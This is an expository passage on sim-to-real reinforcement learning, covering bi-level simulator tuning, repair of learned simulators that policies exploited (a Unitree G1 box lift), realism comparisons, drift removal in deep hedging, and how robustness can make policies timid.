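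Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026) describe how to search for such settings automatically in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*. An inner loop trains a policy in the simulator. An outer loop runs that policy in the real setting and adjusts the simulator to raise the real score. For this, the outer loop has to know how the trained policy would change if the simulator did. Let θ stand for the simulator's settings, φ for the policy's parameters, and g(φ, θ) for the slope of the simulated score as φ changes. Training ends when g is zero, which implies

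dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ × ∂g/∂θ

In the share example, the chosen order size is inversely proportional to the simulator's impact setting, so lowering the setting by 1% raises the order size by about 1%. Lowering the setting from 11.1 basis points improves real profit until the setting reaches 8.3 basis points.

The team tried the method on a small simulated quadcopter, with a second copy of the simulator standing in for the real world. They initially set the quadcopter's mass in the training simulator to half the correct value, and the resulting policy made the quadcopter hover in the wrong place. After they tuned the simulator, the policy was nearly optimal, although the simulator's mass still differed from the true value. Continuing to train the policy directly in the "real" copy also brought it closer to optimal, so the example doesn't show that tuning the simulator is better than tuning the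 policy. One potential advantage of tuning the simulator is that it may have only a few settings to adjust, whereas a policy network has thousands or more.

The method needs repeated real trials and a lot of computation, and it can settle on simulator settings that are only locally optimal. It also cannot help if no simulator settings lead to a good policy.

### Running the exploit on the real robot

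Amigo and colleagues corrected a learned simulator using data from the policies that exploited its errors. Their Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They trained the simulator on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot moving and handling objects, then trained policies inside it.

The policies learned to score in the simulator without grasping anything. In one case, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the simulated box jumped into its grasp. In another, the box slid towards a hand that was nowhere near it. The team ran these policies on the real robot, where the exploits could not work, recorded the results, and retrained the simulator on the old and new recordings together. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data and removed the errors behind the exploits.

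A policy trained in the repaired simulator lifted the real box in eight of ten trials, and one that imitated human demonstrations lifted it in seven, a difference that could easily be chance. A policy trained in the same simulator with PPO, a widely used trial-and-error algorithm, succeeded only once, which suggests that a repaired simulator is not enough without a suitable training method. The trials did not compare the simulator before and after repair, so they do not measure how much the repair contributed.

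Retraining the simulator on the policy's real runs is efficient because the optimiser finds the errors that matter, and each failed exploit provides data on what the simulator should have predicted. It is less suitable where a failed exploit could cause damage. Kieto could safely retrain a learned simulator of a video game on its policy's newest matches, but an error in a car's simulator might lead the car to drive into something.

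People might be able to spot such errors without a real trial. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing someone two simulated sequences, asking which is more realistic, and training the simulator to make the chosen sequence more probable. The question has to be about realism, because a person asked which sequence solves a maze better might choose the one that goes through a wall.

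They picked sequences from situations where several networks disagreed. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. With randomly chosen starting points, the share reached 93.2%. But a program with access to the true rules supplied the answers, so the results don't show how well people would do. Comparisons also carry little information. Simulators trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match the accuracy from 1,000 observed moves. The method could also miss errors that the networks share, because it looks for errors where they disagree.

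### Removing free profit from simulated markets

A bank that sells an option takes on risk, which it reduces by trading the underlying share and other options. This is called hedging. In *deep hedging*, a neural network learns which trades to make from simulated prices.

Simulated prices usually have some *drift*, an average tendency to rise or fall that the developer estimated from past data. This estimate is imprecise. With ten years of data and an annual volatility of 16%, its standard error is about 5 percentage points a year. A network trained on these prices learns to bet on the drift as well as to hedge, and the bets lose their value if the estimated drift was only luck.

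Hans Buehler and colleagues addressed this in *Deep Hedging: Learning to Remove the Drift* (2021). They first train a policy that has nothing to hedge and trades only for profit. Any advantage it finds is what they call *statistical arbitrage*, a profit on average from a position that costs nothing to set up. They then change the probabilities of the simulated price paths, making the paths on which this policy gains less likely and those on which it loses more likely. In a common version, they multiply each path's probability by a number proportional to

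exp(−a × gain)

where a measures how strongly the trader dislikes risk. Finally, they train the hedging network with the new probabilities.

Suppose a share rises by $1 with a probability of 60% and falls by $1 otherwise. With a equal to 1, the profit-seeking policy buys about 0.2 shares. The formula multiplies the 60% by about 0.82 and the 40% by about 1.22, which makes both about 0.49. Rescaled to add up to 1, both probabilities become 50%, so neither buying nor selling short makes a profit on average. If trading is costly, the method leaves some drift, but not enough to cover the cost of exploiting it.

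Like Dann's method, this one trains a policy to find the simulator's weakness and then removes that weakness. It needs no new market data, because the developer decides in advance that a hedge should not depend on free profit. Buehler and colleagues found that the resulting hedges were less sensitive to errors in the estimated simulator.

The correction also removes any real drift, so it suits a bank that wants to reduce risk but not a fund that trades for profit. The correction only changes how likely the simulated paths are, so if the simulator never produces a crash, the hedging network is still not trained on one.

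### Robustness can make policies timid

Preparing a policy for many possible conditions can make it perform worse in the one it meets. Anand and colleagues object in their earlier paper that robustness to different conditions does not produce the best real performance. Suppose a walking robot has three possible gaits, and the developer doesn't know how slippery the real floor is.

| Gait | Slippery floor | Normal floor | Rough floor | Average | Worst case |
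|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Training only on the normal floor produces the fast gait, randomisation produces the medium one, and training for the worst case produces the slow one. If the real floor is normal, the medium gait scores 2 points less than the fast one, and the slow gait scores 5 points less. Muratore and colleagues observed this trade-off in simulation, where EPOpt performed somewhat worse under standard conditions but better under difficult ones, such as low friction.

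Penalties can have a similar effect. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that penalties limit exploration and keep a policy from working well in new situations. In Singh's audit, such a penalty led one policy to avoid walking altogether. Developers have to find the right strength by testing, since it can differ between tasks. Chen and colleagues found that a moderate penalty (α = 0.3) worked best on two groups of tasks, while a stronger one (α = 1) worked best on the third, where the simulator's errors built up more.

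The excavator took about 230 seconds to remove an obstacle, compared with about 100 for human experts. Kadokawa and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a digging motion that they designed by hand, which moves the bucket slowly through many intermediate points so that the obstacle doesn't fall out. Most of the delay therefore doesn't seem to be another example of an overly cautious policy.

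In the excavator study, the difficulty of the task probably hindered learning more than the randomisation did. Policies trained on buried obstacles from the start, with every factor varying, succeeded in at most about 30% of simulated trials. Gradually widening the random ranges did not solve the problem. Success rose above 90% within three days of training when the policies started with an obstacle on bare ground, then trained with a flat layer of soil added, and finally with the obstacle buried under piles of soil.

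How much performance a robust policy gives up depends on how uncertain the developer is about real conditions. If the developer takes a few measurements and finds that the robot's floor is not slippery, the fast gait has both the best average, 9, and the best worst case, 8. Real data can therefore make a policy less conservative as well as safer, because it narrows the range of conditions the policy has to handle.
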